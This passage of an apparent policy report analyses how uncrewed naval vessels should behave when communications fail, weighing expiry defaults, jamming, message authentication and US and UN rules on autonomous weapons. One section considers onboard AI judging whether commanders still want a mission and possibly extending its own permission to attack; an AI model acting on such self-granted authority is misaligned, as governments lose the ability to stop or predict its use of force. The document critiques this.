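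The Seaglider also counts dives without contact and can respond in stages. With one set of options in the manual, it floats higher after one dive without contact to position its antenna better. After ten, it tries to stay where it is and spends extra time at the surface. Other options send it to an escape point or have it check for signed text messages containing new commands. APL-UW's *RevE software notes* warn that the codes for these options differ between two versions of the glider's software, so an update could unintentionally change the expiry action.

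The Monterey Bay Aquarium Research Institute runs a research submersible with a routine called *NeedComms*. By default, the routine sends the vehicle to the surface an hour after it was last there, where it tries to communicate for up to 30 minutes. If it can't make contact, it gets a position fix and dives again. Operators get regular chances to recall it, but it continues its mission even without contact.

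| Expiry action | What it preserves | What it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Return home | The vessel | A wanted mission ends, and the route home may have become dangerous |
| Wait in a set area | The vessel and the option to resume | Bad weather, a drained battery, or discovery by an enemy |
| Surface and call | A chance to end the silence | Detection at each attempt |
| Disarm but keep observing | The patrol and its intelligence | An unwanted presence continues, and the vessel can't defend itself |
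| Sink itself | Secrets that an enemy could take from a captured vessel | A radio fault destroys the vessel, and explosives may end up on the seabed |

Short renewal periods are practical if the vessel can reverse the action it takes after missing a signal. In the 28-day example with a one-day period, 76 percent of missions end early if any missed signal sends the vessel home for good. If the vessel instead waits for the next signal, it loses an average of 1.4 days, or 5 percent of the mission. SAC's bombers mostly lacked the fuel to wait.

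Sinking is the hardest action to justify as an immediate response. If 24 vessels share a satellite network and sink themselves after three days of silence, one four-day outage could destroy the whole fleet. Sinking makes more sense as a last step, perhaps when capture is imminent or the vessel lacks the power to get home.

Doing nothing when authority expires is also risky. In May 2026, Greek fishermen found a drone boat in a cave on the island of Lefkada. Miami Herald's *Greece investigating Ukrainian-made naval drone found in cave at island* reports that it had three detonators, and DW reports that experts found explosives on board. Newswav's *Sea drone packed with explosives strands on Greek holiday island* reports that witnesses said the engine was still running, which raised the suspicion that the operators had lost contact and the boat had kept going until it hit the shore. If so, either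 it had no effective expiry action or its expiry action failed.

### Keeping the patrol but not the weapons

A vessel can have different authorization periods for different activities. In a split design, permission to sail might last until recall, or for two weeks at a time, while permission to use force lasts a day. When permission to use force expires, the vessel makes its weapons safe and leaves any area it entered only to attack. It continues to watch, record and listen for messages, but it can use its weapons again only after receiving a new go signal that specifically covers force.

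If permission to use force lasts one day, the vessel with orders to mine a strait on day 24 needs that day's signal and has a 1 in 20 chance of missing it. If permission lasts three days, any of the last three signals will do, and the chance of missing all three is 1 in 8,000, but the vessel could be acting on a decision almost three days old. Neither choice puts the patrol at risk. A vessel that misses its chance on day 24 can still lay the mines on day 25 if a signal arrives and the government still wants them there.

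The main argument for this design is that it applies each default where its errors do the least harm. It could be acceptable both to a navy that won't let a radio fault end a patrol and to a government that won't let a machine attack on old orders.

Weapons can outlast the permission to use them. A small attack drone launched an hour before the period ends might still be circling three hours later. The vessel should stop launching early enough for the flight to finish within the period, or the drone should have its own timer. Mines are harder, because those laid under a three-day permission can stay dangerous for months. A go signal for mines should specify how long they may stay live, and the mines need a reliable way to switch themselves off.

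The timer also has to disable the weapon when the authorized period ends. If the same software plans the mission, keeps the time and fires, one error could leave the weapon able to fire after that. A separate circuit that cuts power to the launcher would be safer. SAC trusted its B-52 crews without such a lock, but it is harder to trust a computer that may have restarted with a corrupted plan.

Self-defense is the most awkward case. A disarmed vessel is easier to capture, so a navy might want an exception that lets it fire on anyone who tries to board. The vessel could then use force without current permission, perhaps against a fishing crew or a coast guard that had come to investigate a silent boat. The argument for this exception is weaker than on a crewed ship because there is nobody aboard to protect. The vessel could protect much of what matters by moving away or erasing sensitive data.

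If a government has promised to withdraw its forces from an area, a vessel that keeps watching from inside it breaks that promise even with its weapons off, and the other side can't see that they are off. Permission to stay in a sensitive area therefore needs its own limit, even if permission to remain at sea does not.

### Conditions instead of dates

Commanders could also tie authority to events. An order might allow the vessel to mine the strait only if an enemy fleet leaves port, or withdraw permission if the vessel can't establish its position. Research gliders already have rules like the second one. A Seaglider can stop diving after a set number of days without a position fix, and some of its other limits depend on battery voltage.

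The best argument for conditions is that they can follow the reason for the order more closely than a date does. Suppose the government wants the strait mined only if an invasion fleet sails. If the fleet leaves on day 12, just after the enemy has cut communications, a vessel with a one-day authorization period would lose its authority to lay mines when its government most needed them. Under a conditional order, political leaders would have decided beforehand, with time to think. They might also deter an invasion by letting the other side know that cutting communications would not protect its fleet.

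A vessel can act only on what its sensors can detect. The Seaglider, for example, can't see whether there is ice above it, so in polar waters it can be set to compare the water temperature with the freezing point and surface only if the water is warm enough. The required margin depends on a code for expected ice conditions. With the code at 2 and the manual's example value, the water has to be more than 0.3°C above freezing. Temperature is a reasonable substitute for seeing ice, but a vessel has no comparable way to detect a ceasefire, which may change nothing within range of its sensors for days.

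Repeated checks also raise the risk of a false report. Software could mistake some of the many ships in a busy port for the invasion fleet. If it checks four times a day and wrongly reports the fleet once in 1,000 checks, the chance of at least one false report in 28 days is about 11 percent, assuming independent errors.

A condition can narrow the vessel's authority or extend it, and extending it is riskier. If sighting an enemy fleet can replace a current go signal, a sensor error can cause an attack after permission has run out. Requiring both the signal and the sighting prevents this. But the vessel in the invasion example must be able to act when no signal can get through, so it needs the riskier version. A government that wants this should understand that it has chosen continue-unless-recalled for an invasion, triggered by the sighting of a fleet.

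### Letting onboard AI judge what commanders want

A more ambitious proposal would have an AI system aboard the vessel judge whether its commanders would still want the mission. Naval captains have long made this judgment, as *Shenandoah*'s captain did when he gave up his mission after reading newspaper reports.

An AI system could draw on similar evidence. Even if its military link has failed, the vessel may still pick up civilian radio, which would probably report a ceasefire, and it may detect that merchant ships have returned to the strait or that warships have left. It seems perverse to build a vessel that can receive and understand this news and then have it lay mines because nobody sent the right code. An AI system could also notice problems that nobody had included in a list of conditions, such as a hospital ship anchored where the mines should go.

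Some evidence about whether the government still wants the mission would be persuasive, but much of it would leave substantial doubt. Suppose the vessel has had no contact since departure, and there is a 1 percent chance each day that the government changes its mind. By day 24, there is a 21 percent chance that it no longer wants the mission. Seeing merchant ships use the strait freely would raise that chance to 69 percent, if this is eight times as likely when the mission is no longer wanted. Seeing enemy warships patrol as before would instead lower it from 21 percent to 6 percent, if this is four times as likely when the mission is still wanted. Even a 6 percent chance is too high to justify the attack if laying unwanted mines is more than about 15 times as bad as failing to lay wanted ones.

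A government may also change its mind for reasons that cannot be detected at sea, such as secret talks or an ally's private objection. Cantwell's account of the RQ-4D shows that even a simpler aircraft depends heavily on its link. It can keep itself in the air, but it relies on its pilot to know about borders, threats and fuel. Cantwell thought more sensors and connections could reduce this dependence, though each addition would cost millions of dollars, and expected future systems that use lethal force to need more data links. AI has improved greatly since 2021, so a current system would probably reason far better from the same evidence, but it still could not know about secret talks or a private objection unless someone told it.

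Its judgment could be biased, too. A system trained mainly on successful missions might treat a ceasefire broadcast as an enemy trick, just as some of *Shenandoah*'s officers dismissed the news of Lee's surrender. Some broadcasts would be tricks, which makes the error hard to train out. Testing would be difficult because the important cases are rare and each war ends differently.

Cantwell wrote that an aircraft without its links should behave in a "safe, effective, but most of all, predictable manner". With a fixed authorization period, headquarters knows the latest time a silent vessel can have permission to attack. If onboard AI can extend that permission, headquarters no longer knows this and has to guess what the AI has concluded from evidence nobody on shore can see.

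These objections are much weaker if the AI can only stop the mission. A system that receives news of a ceasefire on day 2 of a three-day period could disarm the vessel at once and wait for confirmation. If the news was wrong, the government would lose some time or miss an attack it wanted. If the system missed the news, the original deadline would still apply. But a stop-only system would not help a government that wants its vessels to keep fighting after losing contact. The AI would then need the ability to attack without current permission, and it could mistakenly carry out attacks the government had already decided against.

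## What jamming and forged messages do to each default

The calculations so far assume that messages are missed by chance, but in a war an enemy may be responsible. An enemy that knows how a vessel responds to silence can choose which message to interfere with. Ukrainska Pravda's *A shield against FPV drones* (2025) explains that when jamming cuts a small drone's radio link, the drone crashes or, if it can, returns to base. Jamming therefore triggers whatever response the drone's designers chose for lost contact.

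### Four attacks and who would want them

An opponent can block a message or forge one, and the message can be a go signal or a recall signal.

| Attack | Under positive control | Under continue-unless-recalled | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the go signal | A wanted mission stops when its authorization period ends | No effect, because the mission doesn't need a go signal | The enemy |
| Block the recall | Little effect, because the mission stops anyway when the period ends | An unwanted mission carries on | Anyone who wants the fighting to continue |
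| Forge a go signal | An unwanted mission carries on | Usually no effect, though it might restart a mission that a recall had stopped | Anyone who wants the fighting to continue |
| Forge a recall | A wanted mission stops, but jamming would have stopped it too | A wanted mission stops | The enemy |

An enemy usually wants to stop the mission. Jamming is enough to do this under positive control, but under continue-unless-recalled the enemy has to forge a recall, which is much harder if the vessel checks its messages properly.

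Some people may want a mission to go ahead after the government that launched it wants it stopped. A third country might profit from a war between two rivals, or officers at home might oppose a ceasefire their government has just signed. Hard-liners on the enemy's side might welcome an attack on their own shipping if it wrecked peace talks. Under positive control, these people would have to forge a go signal. Under continue-unless-recalled, they only have to keep the recall from arriving, and somebody at home might manage that without a jammer. In 1967 a misrouted message helped keep *Liberty* in danger for hours, and an officer who wanted a mission to continue could misroute a recall on purpose.

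The default therefore determines which opponents can succeed by blocking messages and which have to forge them. In the middle of a war, a navy has much more to fear from enemy jamming than from someone deliberately blocking a recall, which favors continue-unless-recalled. Around a ceasefire, deliberate blocking of a recall becomes more likely and would do more harm.

Continue-unless-recalled also gives the enemy a reason to let some messages through. If it believes that vessels outside its ports will lay mines unless recalled, it endangers its own ships by jamming those vessels during ceasefire talks. Under positive control, it can jam from the first day without that risk. But this restraint depends on the enemy knowing the rule and being able to jam selectively. A jammer that protects a harbor from other drones may also block the recall.

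### Stopping a whole fleet with silence

If 24 vessels each need a new go signal every day, scattered faults stop only one or two at a time, but an enemy that jams every link for a day stops all 24. The enemy doesn't have to find or sink any of them, and it can pick the day when they matter most. This is the strongest military argument against positive control. Adopting the rule also gives a navy's enemies a reason to buy more jammers.

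Jamming could greatly raise the threshold for choosing positive control. For a mission with a 2 percent chance of being unwanted, the rule for a single decision favors positive control only if an unwanted mission would do more than 49 times as much harm as a false abort, assuming both signals fail equally often. If jamming raises the chance of missing a go signal to 90 percent, while recalls still fail 5 percent of the time because the enemy wants them to arrive, the threshold rises to 882 times. A false abort also does more harm than before, since no unaffected vessels remain to cover for the ones that stopped.

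One defense against jamming is to send the go signal over several independent channels, such as a satellite link, high-frequency radio and a relay through another ship. If an enemy has a 50 percent chance of blocking each of three channels on a given day, and blocking one doesn't help it block the others, it blocks all three 12.5 percent of the time. If all three depend on the same satellites, the figure stays at 50 percent. Russian forces faced this kind of loss on 1 February 2026, when SpaceX blocked Starlink for Russian users in Ukraine. The Institute for the Study of War judged that the block was already hurting Russia's ability to hit Ukrainian supply lines at longer ranges but was unlikely to end the campaign. Russian forces were already using mesh networks, in which radios relay messages to one another, and were looking for other substitutes.

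A navy can also lengthen the authorization period. With a three-day period and daily signals, the enemy has to block every channel continuously for three days. A jammer is a powerful transmitter, so the longer it runs, the more time the navy has to find and attack it. But the vessels may then act on outdated intent for up to three days.

The third reply is the split design, in which silence ends only the permission to fire. Jamming then pauses the fleet's attacks instead of sending it home. Even a pause can be enough for the enemy, because an invasion force might cross a strait in a day, and a minelayer that regains its permission the next morning would be too late to stop it. A government that can't accept that risk is left with a conditional order for an invasion, which a false sighting could trigger.

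### Links lost in Ukraine

The best recent evidence on jamming comes from Ukraine, but much of it is units reporting their own success. 7th Air Assault Corps' *95% of enemy drones neutralized by EW systems* (2025) gives the figure in its title as a maximum, "up to 95%", but not how often the corps reaches it. (EW is electronic warfare, which includes jamming.) According to Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian unit downs 696 Russian drones in 19 days without firing shot*, operators from Ukraine's 413th Regiment reported suppressing 646 first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers by live video, and 50 Molniya drones, or about 37 drones a day in total. A failure rate can't be calculated from these figures without a count of the drones that got through.

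Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, found that drones succeed in 10 to 20 percent of strikes without autonomous guidance at the end of the flight, and in around 70 to 80 percent with it. According to DroneXL (2026), which reports the finding, a human picks the target and the drone flies only the last 100 to 1,000 metres alone. A unit can then destroy a target with one or two drones instead of eight or nine. Not all of this gain comes from surviving jamming, because the guidance also removes pilot error over that distance.

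Troops also have a simpler remedy in drones that trail a fibre-optic cable and so have no radio signal to jam. The share of these drones in Ukraine's National Guard rose from about a fifth to 70 percent, according to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026). This remedy won't work for a vessel on an ocean patrol, which can't trail a cable home.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026), by Bondar and Matt Mande, argues that every drone, ground robot and uncrewed surface vessel today depends on continuous contact with an operator. Most of them fall or drift off course if they lose contact. Bondar and Mande write that nobody has yet fielded a system that does everything itself, from planning its route to choosing how to strike, though they think Russia has come closest with a drone called V2U.

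An attack on Kyiv on 2 December 2026 shows what can happen when jammed weapons carry on. Russia launched 35 jet-powered drones, almost all at the capital, and the attacks killed 10 people and injured 59, according to *'Center of Kyiv burning' as Russian drones kill 10, including 16-year-old* (Heins, 2026). Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, said that one jamming system over the city blocked satellite navigation and another radio control. In *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically* (The New Voice of Ukraine, 2026), he says that when Shahed drones, the type Russia uses most, lose remote guidance, they normally search for a target until they run out of fuel. That day they followed a different program, and he thought they were striking more or less at random on their own guidance.

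UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine's Electronic Warfare Defenses Can't Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones* carries the same statement, so the two reports are not independent evidence. Beskrestnov inferred the drones' behavior from where they hit, and he did not say how many had lost contact or how many of those struck something. If he is right, jamming made the drones less accurate but did not stop them. It would also have blocked a recall sent by radio, for example after a ceasefire.

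### Outages without an enemy

Links also fail or are restricted when no enemy is jamming them. Marine Link reports that intermittent connection problems, whose causes were not immediately clear, had disrupted another series of tests in the weeks before the Starlink outage that stranded two dozen US Navy vessels in August 2025. Bryan Clark, a specialist in autonomous warfare at the Hudson Institute, still thought Starlink's low cost and wide coverage were worth the risk of an outage.

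The problems with Starshield, SpaceX's military network, began on 14 October 2026 and may have been caused deliberately. Ukrainian drones lost their connection above 160 kilometres per hour, which mattered most for the interceptors that chase Russia's jet-powered drones. ISW calculated that Ukraine's interception rate for those jet-powered drones fell from 77 percent to about 74 percent over the next ten days, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *ISW finds Ukraine’s jet-drone defenses remain strong despite Starshield problems* (2026). The drop was probably small because Ukraine also had fighter jets and gun turrets. A fleet with several independent channels would have similar protection.

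Accounts of who was responsible conflict. CBS News' *Ukraine says Starlink speeds restored as Elon Musk admits SpaceX throttled service* (2026) links the slowdown to drone strikes. But *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* (Cook, 2026) reports that Musk denied responsibility for the limits on Starshield and said its use was up to the US government. Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president, said on 24 October that normal speeds had returned, but two soldiers told Cook in mid-November that the limits were still in place. SpaceX told Zelensky that there were no restrictions, only a technical problem, but he did not believe it.

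No uncrewed ship travels at 160 kilometres per hour, so this limit would not have affected one. But the block on Russian users in February shows that SpaceX can also cut off chosen customers. Under positive control, a company that carries the go signal could stop another country's fleet by refusing to transmit the signal, and a government with power over the company could make it refuse. Under continue-unless-recalled, the most either could do is delay a recall, which they would rarely want to do.

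### From minutes in the air to weeks at sea

Most of the Ukrainian figures describe flights of minutes, so their loss rates don't apply directly to a ship. A first-person-view drone needs its link almost every second because the pilot steers by the video it sends back, whereas a vessel needs only one short message before its authorization period ends. Jamming failures aren't random, because a jammer that blocks one attempt may block every attempt that day. If they were random, and nine out of ten hourly attempts failed, the vessel would still have a 92 percent chance of receiving at least one message in a day. A count of drones brought down in 19 days doesn't measure how long an enemy could keep a vessel out of contact, which is what a navy needs to know.

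The risk of jamming also depends on location. Drones at the front fly close to many jammers, while a vessel in mid-ocean may be thousands of kilometres from the nearest one on land. The vessel would be more exposed outside a defended strait, which is where it would need permission to lay mines. Commanders could send the go signal while the vessel is still in open water, but the decision would then be older when the vessel acts on it.

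A long voyage is harder in other ways. Ukrainska Pravda describes drones moving to new radio frequencies since 2023 as each side learned to jam the old ones. Crews at the front can fit new equipment between flights, but a vessel that left port a month ago still has the antennas it sailed with. A vessel in the open ocean also can't use stored images of terrain, which Russia has begun giving its attack drones so that they can navigate without satellite signals, according to Murdoch (2026) in *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery*.

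Drones that can finish an attack alone succeed several times as often as those that cannot, so both sides have good reason to build them, and navies will feel the same pressure under jamming. With a small drone, a government gives up almost no political control. At 100 kilometres per hour, the last 1,000 metres take 36 seconds, and the government is very unlikely to change its mind in that time. A vessel that carries on for three weeks is alone for about 50,000 times as long. The success of terminal guidance is good evidence that weapons need less contact to hit their targets, but it doesn't show whether a government still wants a month-old order carried out.

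### How a message proves its origin and age

Ukraine's experience suggests that jamming is easier than forging messages, at least on the radio links of small drones. Schwennesen judges in *Eyewitness to war* that Russian electronic warfare is far more effective at drowning signals in noise than at systematic deception. Well-designed authentication makes forging harder still, because it lets a vessel reject nearly all forged messages, but it does nothing against jamming.

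In the simplest method, headquarters and the vessel share a secret number called a key. Headquarters runs the message and the key through a calculation that produces a short code, and sends the code with the message. The vessel repeats the calculation and compares its result with the code it received. If anyone has changed a single character, the codes will not match. A forger without the key can only guess the code, and the chance of guessing a 128-bit code correctly is about 1 in 340 trillion trillion trillion.

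A digital signature uses two related keys. Headquarters signs with a private key that never leaves its premises, and the vessel checks the signature with a public key that can't create one. Signatures are longer than shared-key codes, so they take longer to send over the slow radio links that reach submerged vessels. At 50 bits a second, a common 64-byte signature takes about ten seconds. One standard type designed to resist quantum computers is 2,420 bytes long and would take more than six minutes.

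A genuine go signal can also be out of date but still carry a valid code. If headquarters numbers its messages, the vessel can reject any number it has already passed. Numbering alone wouldn't catch a go signal that first arrives several days late, so each signal should also include the time its permission ends. It should identify the vessel and the mission too, so that permission for one patrol can't authorize another. These checks can show that someone with the key sent the message recently, but not that the sender was acting for the government or meant to send it.

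Losing a key and having one stolen cause different problems, and their effects depend on the default.

| | Positive control | Continue-unless-recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters loses its key and can't sign messages | Every vessel stops when its authorization period ends | Nobody can recall any vessel |
| An opponent steals the key | It can forge permission for an unwanted attack. An enemy that only wants to stop the fleet gains little, because jamming could already do that | It can forge a recall and stop the fleet, which jamming could not do |

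Under positive control, a stolen key mainly endangers political control, while a lost key is mainly a military problem. The reverse is true under continue-unless-recalled, which also gives an enemy more reason to steal the key, because the enemy needs it to stop the fleet.

Theft is a realistic concern for vessels with nobody aboard to guard or destroy the equipment. *US admits underwater drone loss as Iran claims seizure* (Singsit, 2026) reports that the United States confirmed in September 2026 that it had lost an older autonomous underwater drone, after Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had captured one at the entrance to the Strait of Hormuz. If a captured vessel holds a secret key that the whole fleet shares, its captors may be able to sign messages to all the other vessels. Giving each vessel its own key limits the damage to one vessel. With digital signatures, the captors get only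 a public key, which can't sign messages.

If headquarters suspects that a key has been stolen, it can send out new keys, but the enemy may jam that message too. Setting an expiry date for each key before departure is safer, because a thief can't use the key to forge messages after that date, even if the vessel receives nothing from headquarters. Under positive control, this ensures that the vessel eventually stops if headquarters goes silent. Without an expiry date, a thief could keep it going by sending forged renewals.

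A navy could also require two separately stored keys to permit the use of force and only one to stop it. An enemy who stole one key could then halt an attack but not start one. Allowing one key to stop an attack adds little risk under positive control, because the enemy could already stop it by jamming. The added risk is greater under continue-unless-recalled, where the enemy needs to forge a recall and could do so with the one stolen key.

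## What current rules require when contact is lost

The most detailed public rules on autonomous weapons are in US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which applies across the US military. The current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), doesn't ban autonomous weapons, which it defines as weapons that can select and engage targets without further human intervention once activated. Designs must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Outside a few exempt categories, senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before it enters service.

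The directive excludes unarmed platforms, so it doesn't cover a survey vessel. It also excludes mines, so it's unclear whether it covers the vessel with orders to mine a strait on day 24. Laying a mine isn't obviously the same as selecting and engaging a target, which the mine does later. The Pentagon might still treat the vessel as a weapon system, especially if it also carried torpedoes or attack drones, but its designers could argue that the directive doesn't cover minelaying. The provisions below apply more clearly to a vessel that fires at targets itself.

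### Limits on time and area

Under the directive, a weapon must complete its engagements within a time and an area that match what its commanders and operators intend. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get more input from an operator before continuing. The 2012 version limited only the time. Scharre, who led the group that drafted that version, concluded in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) that the new limit on area means the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons that are "unbounded in time and geography".

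Suppose commanders order a vessel to attack a particular warship inside a 50-mile box before noon on day 24. If it hasn't fired by then, it must stop unless it can reach someone who authorizes it to continue. The vessel is therefore under positive control once it reaches its limits, much as a bomber was at the fail-safe point.

Before noon, though, it may attack even if it has heard nothing for three weeks, because the provision depends on the time and area limits, not on whether contact is lost. The directive also sets no maximum for either limit. A commander who intends a 28-day window and an area the size of a small sea has probably complied, which amounts to a continue-unless-recalled default with an end date.

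It is also unclear whose intentions count, and when. If the weapon had to match what commanders want on day 24, a vessel out of contact couldn't check whether it was complying. The workable reading is that the weapon must match what they wanted when they sent it, but then the provision doesn't prevent attacks they no longer want. The glossary has the same gap. It defines an "unintended engagement" as force against people or objects that commanders or operators "did not intend" to target. If they selected a ship in week one but would have spared it by week three, an attack on it in week three arguably doesn't qualify.

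### The sentence that disappeared in 2023

The earlier version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), specifically addressed lost communications for semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. If such a weapon was aboard an uncrewed platform, designers had to ensure that it would not select and engage new targets by itself when its link degraded or failed.

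The 2023 version has no such sentence, but the change is smaller than it looks. The new version still defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one intended to engage only targets an operator has selected. A weapon intended to start choosing targets when its link fails has an autonomous mode, so it must go to senior review unless another exemption covers it. The 2012 rule also allowed exceptions through senior review. Scharre's notes on the most significant changes don't mention the deletion.

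The current rules still dropped the old sentence's requirement that engineers design for a broken link. The current definition depends on what engineers intend the weapon to do, so an engineer who never considers a broken link could satisfy it and still build a weapon that behaves badly when the link breaks.

Even the 2012 sentence would have allowed a vessel to keep acting on old orders after losing contact. No targets could be added to the list once contact ended, but the weapon could still attack any target already on it.

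The list can also become outdated. A "specific target group" can be a particular flotilla of enemy ships, so an operator could select one before the autonomous vessel sails. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a drone swarm sent against a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives, and it isn't clear whether the drones are permitted to hunt for them one by one. A flotilla has far longer to disperse if the autonomous vessel takes three weeks to reach it. Some of its ships may be in port, and others may have joined a convoy with neutral merchant ships.

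### No default for a whole mission

Both provisions govern engagements, and neither covers whether a vessel that has lost contact should stay on patrol, enter another state's waters or go home. No other part of the directive sets a default for a whole mission. The military services must write tactics and procedures for their weapons, and combatant commanders must include them in mission planning. The directive leaves the choice between the two defaults to those documents, which are often secret.

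Two other passages are indirectly relevant. One requires clear procedures for operators to "activate and deactivate system functions". The other, from the department's ethical principles for AI, requires the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that show unintended behavior. This second requirement might not cover a vessel that carries out an outdated order exactly as written, because its behavior could be considered intended.

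The strongest textual argument for positive control comes from combining two definitions. An "operator-supervised" autonomous weapon must let operators step in and end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage, even if the system has failed. The Department of Defense counts communications degradation and jamming among the causes of failure. Taken literally, these definitions require that operators be able to stop the weapon while an enemy is jamming its communications. A backup link that the enemy can't jam would meet this requirement, as would designing the weapon to stop when it loses contact.

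This matters for armed vessels because the 2023 text exempts operator-supervised weapons from senior review when they defend uncrewed vessels against "materiel" targets (equipment, not people). Scharre noted that the Pentagon could now put a supervised weapon such as Aegis, the Navy's air defense system, on an uncrewed vehicle without special approval. But nobody is supervising a weapon on a vessel that has been out of contact for a week, so a program that wants its vessel to defend itself during long silences should need senior review. A lawyer for the program might answer that the definition of "operator-supervised" depends on how engineers designed the weapon, not on whether the link works on a given day.

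A navy could also cite the directive's definition of failure in favor of continue-unless-recalled. Under that definition, minimizing failures means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels "while meeting mission objectives", rather than removing the risk by never engaging. A false abort is therefore a real harm under the directive.

### The update ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Donald Trump ordered an update to the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to complete it and required a review every year after that. The memorandum also called for a classified annex on the same schedule.

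A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of a rapid update. He asked how the Pentagon would reduce those risks if the update shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment over the use of force (Gallego, 2026).

No revised text appears to be public as of early December, three months after the deadline. On 13 August, *DoW Issuances*, the official list of directives from the Department of War (also called the Department of Defense), still listed the directive with its January 2023 date. The department may since have issued a new version without publishing it. Congress should know of any new version, even if it is unpublished, because the secretary must notify the defense committees of any change to the directive within 30 days and explain the reasons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.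 Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The law also requires notice of any waiver of the directive, and a yearly report through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

The memorandum doesn't mention lost contact, but two of its requirements favor opposite responses to it. One is that military AI be "controllable", which the memorandum defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. Commanders can do neither with a vessel that is out of contact, so this requirement favors frequent check-ins and an early stop if a check-in fails.

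It also requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system on which American forces depend. Under positive control, a jammer or a satellite operator could do that by blocking the go signal. An official who prioritized this requirement would want vessels that continue their missions without contact. The split design, with one period for patrolling and a shorter one for using force, would partly satisfy both requirements, since an enemy could suspend the vessel's attacks but not end its patrol.

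### The Senate's provisions on stopping a weapon

Congress may put some of these requirements into law. In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a fiscal 2027 defense bill with a section on autonomous weapons. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Arms Control Association, 2026) lists the section's main requirements. Weapons would have to allow human supervision, include a method of intervention or termination, and have fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control. They would also have to send their controllers adequate monitoring data and record how they selected targets. The bill would write the directive's review process into law while urging the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

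It would also create a repository of system failures, unintended behavior and near misses. If the repository included lost links, officials could begin to measure how long outages last and what vessels do during them. A navy needs this data to choose an authorization period.

At Strategic Air Command, "fail-safe" meant that bombers turned back if nobody reached them. The Senate's fail-safe mechanism would instead let a person take over, but nobody can take control of an uncrewed vessel whose link is dead. For such a vessel, the requirement could mean a backup radio or a routine that brings it to the surface to call for help, though neither would guarantee that anyone answered.

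Similar wording in a stand-alone Senate bill, published on govinfo, leaves a lot of room for exceptions. The bill would require manual control when a system is "degraded, jammed, spoofed", which seems to cover lost contact. But all of its requirements apply only "to the maximum extent practicable", and a system needs a means of ending an attack only "when appropriate given system design". The builder of a vessel designed to hide under water for five days could argue that no such means is appropriate.

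The committee sent *S. 4784* (2026) to the full U.S. Senate on 15 June after an 18–9 vote. The House version would instead direct the Pentagon to update its policies on AI and autonomous weapons, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*. The Senate bill would also authorize a new military command for autonomous systems. In a memo of 30 November, the Pentagon was still planning for the possibility that Congress would not legislate for one, so the Senate provisions had probably not become law by then.

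### What "able to terminate" means for a vessel that cannot hear

A legal duty to be able to terminate an attack could mean at least three things for a vessel at sea. Suppose the vessel surfaces every five days to check for messages and has a 5 percent chance of missing one each time.

| Meaning of "able to terminate" | The vessel with a working antenna | The same vessel with a broken antenna |
|---|---|---|
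| It had a working stop command when it left port | Complies | Complies |
| A stop order will probably reach it within a stated time | Complies if the stated time is at least five days | Doesn't comply |
| It will stop by a known time even if no order reaches it | Complies only if its permission expires | Complies only if its permission expires |

The weakest meaning is the easiest to test because inspectors can check the command at the pier, but it would also allow a vessel that nobody can stop at any point during its patrol.

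The middle one is more useful, but it needs a number. If a government changes its mind at a random moment, the vessel will next listen after two and a half days on average. It has a 95 percent chance of getting the order then, and otherwise it continues for five more days. A law that requires "timely" termination without giving a number leaves the navy to decide whether this is soon enough.

Only the last meaning covers a vessel that cannot receive messages at all. Commanders can still stop such a vessel if its permission expires, because expiry requires no message. This is an unusual sense of "able to terminate", and a court or a weapons inspector might not accept it, since the vessel can go on attacking until its permission expires. But of the three meanings, only this one gives the government a latest possible time for the last attack.

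A regulator could avoid the argument over wording by asking for one figure, the longest time a vessel could keep using force after a decision to stop it if every message fails. That time is three days if each authorization lasts three days, and the rest of the mission if the vessel continues unless recalled.

### The UN talks and other governments

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts particular weapons. A formal group of experts took over in 2017. The group's 2023 report said that states should, when necessary, limit the types of target an autonomous weapon can attack and the duration, area and scale of its operation. This is close to the American directive and has the same weakness, because a state could set the time limit as long as a patrol.

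Proposals on deactivation go further. The International Committee of the Red Cross has called since 2021 for rules that ensure human supervision and "timely intervention and deactivation". A 2023 draft from the United States and several allies included weapons that deactivate or destroy themselves. For a vessel that cannot receive signals, self-deactivation works much better than deactivation by an operator because it doesn't need a link. Neither proposal specifies how long a weapon may be out of contact before it must stop.

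The group was due to report to the treaty's review conference in November 2026. The talks work by consensus, so one government can block a text. Just Security attributed the slow progress partly to disagreement over how to define the weapons. Under the treaty, a new protocol adopted at the conference would take effect only six months after the twentieth state consented to it.

China and Britain have published positions that would treat a silent vessel quite differently. China, which is developing some of the largest undersea vehicles, told the UN talks in 2018 that one mark of an unacceptable autonomous weapon is that nobody can terminate it once it has started. In 2022 it described acceptable ones as weapons that people can suspend at any time. A submerged vessel that listens for messages only every five days doesn't meet that description. But to count as unacceptable, a weapon must also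 have several other traits, including the ability to evolve beyond human expectations, so a vessel that merely can't be reached might fit neither category.

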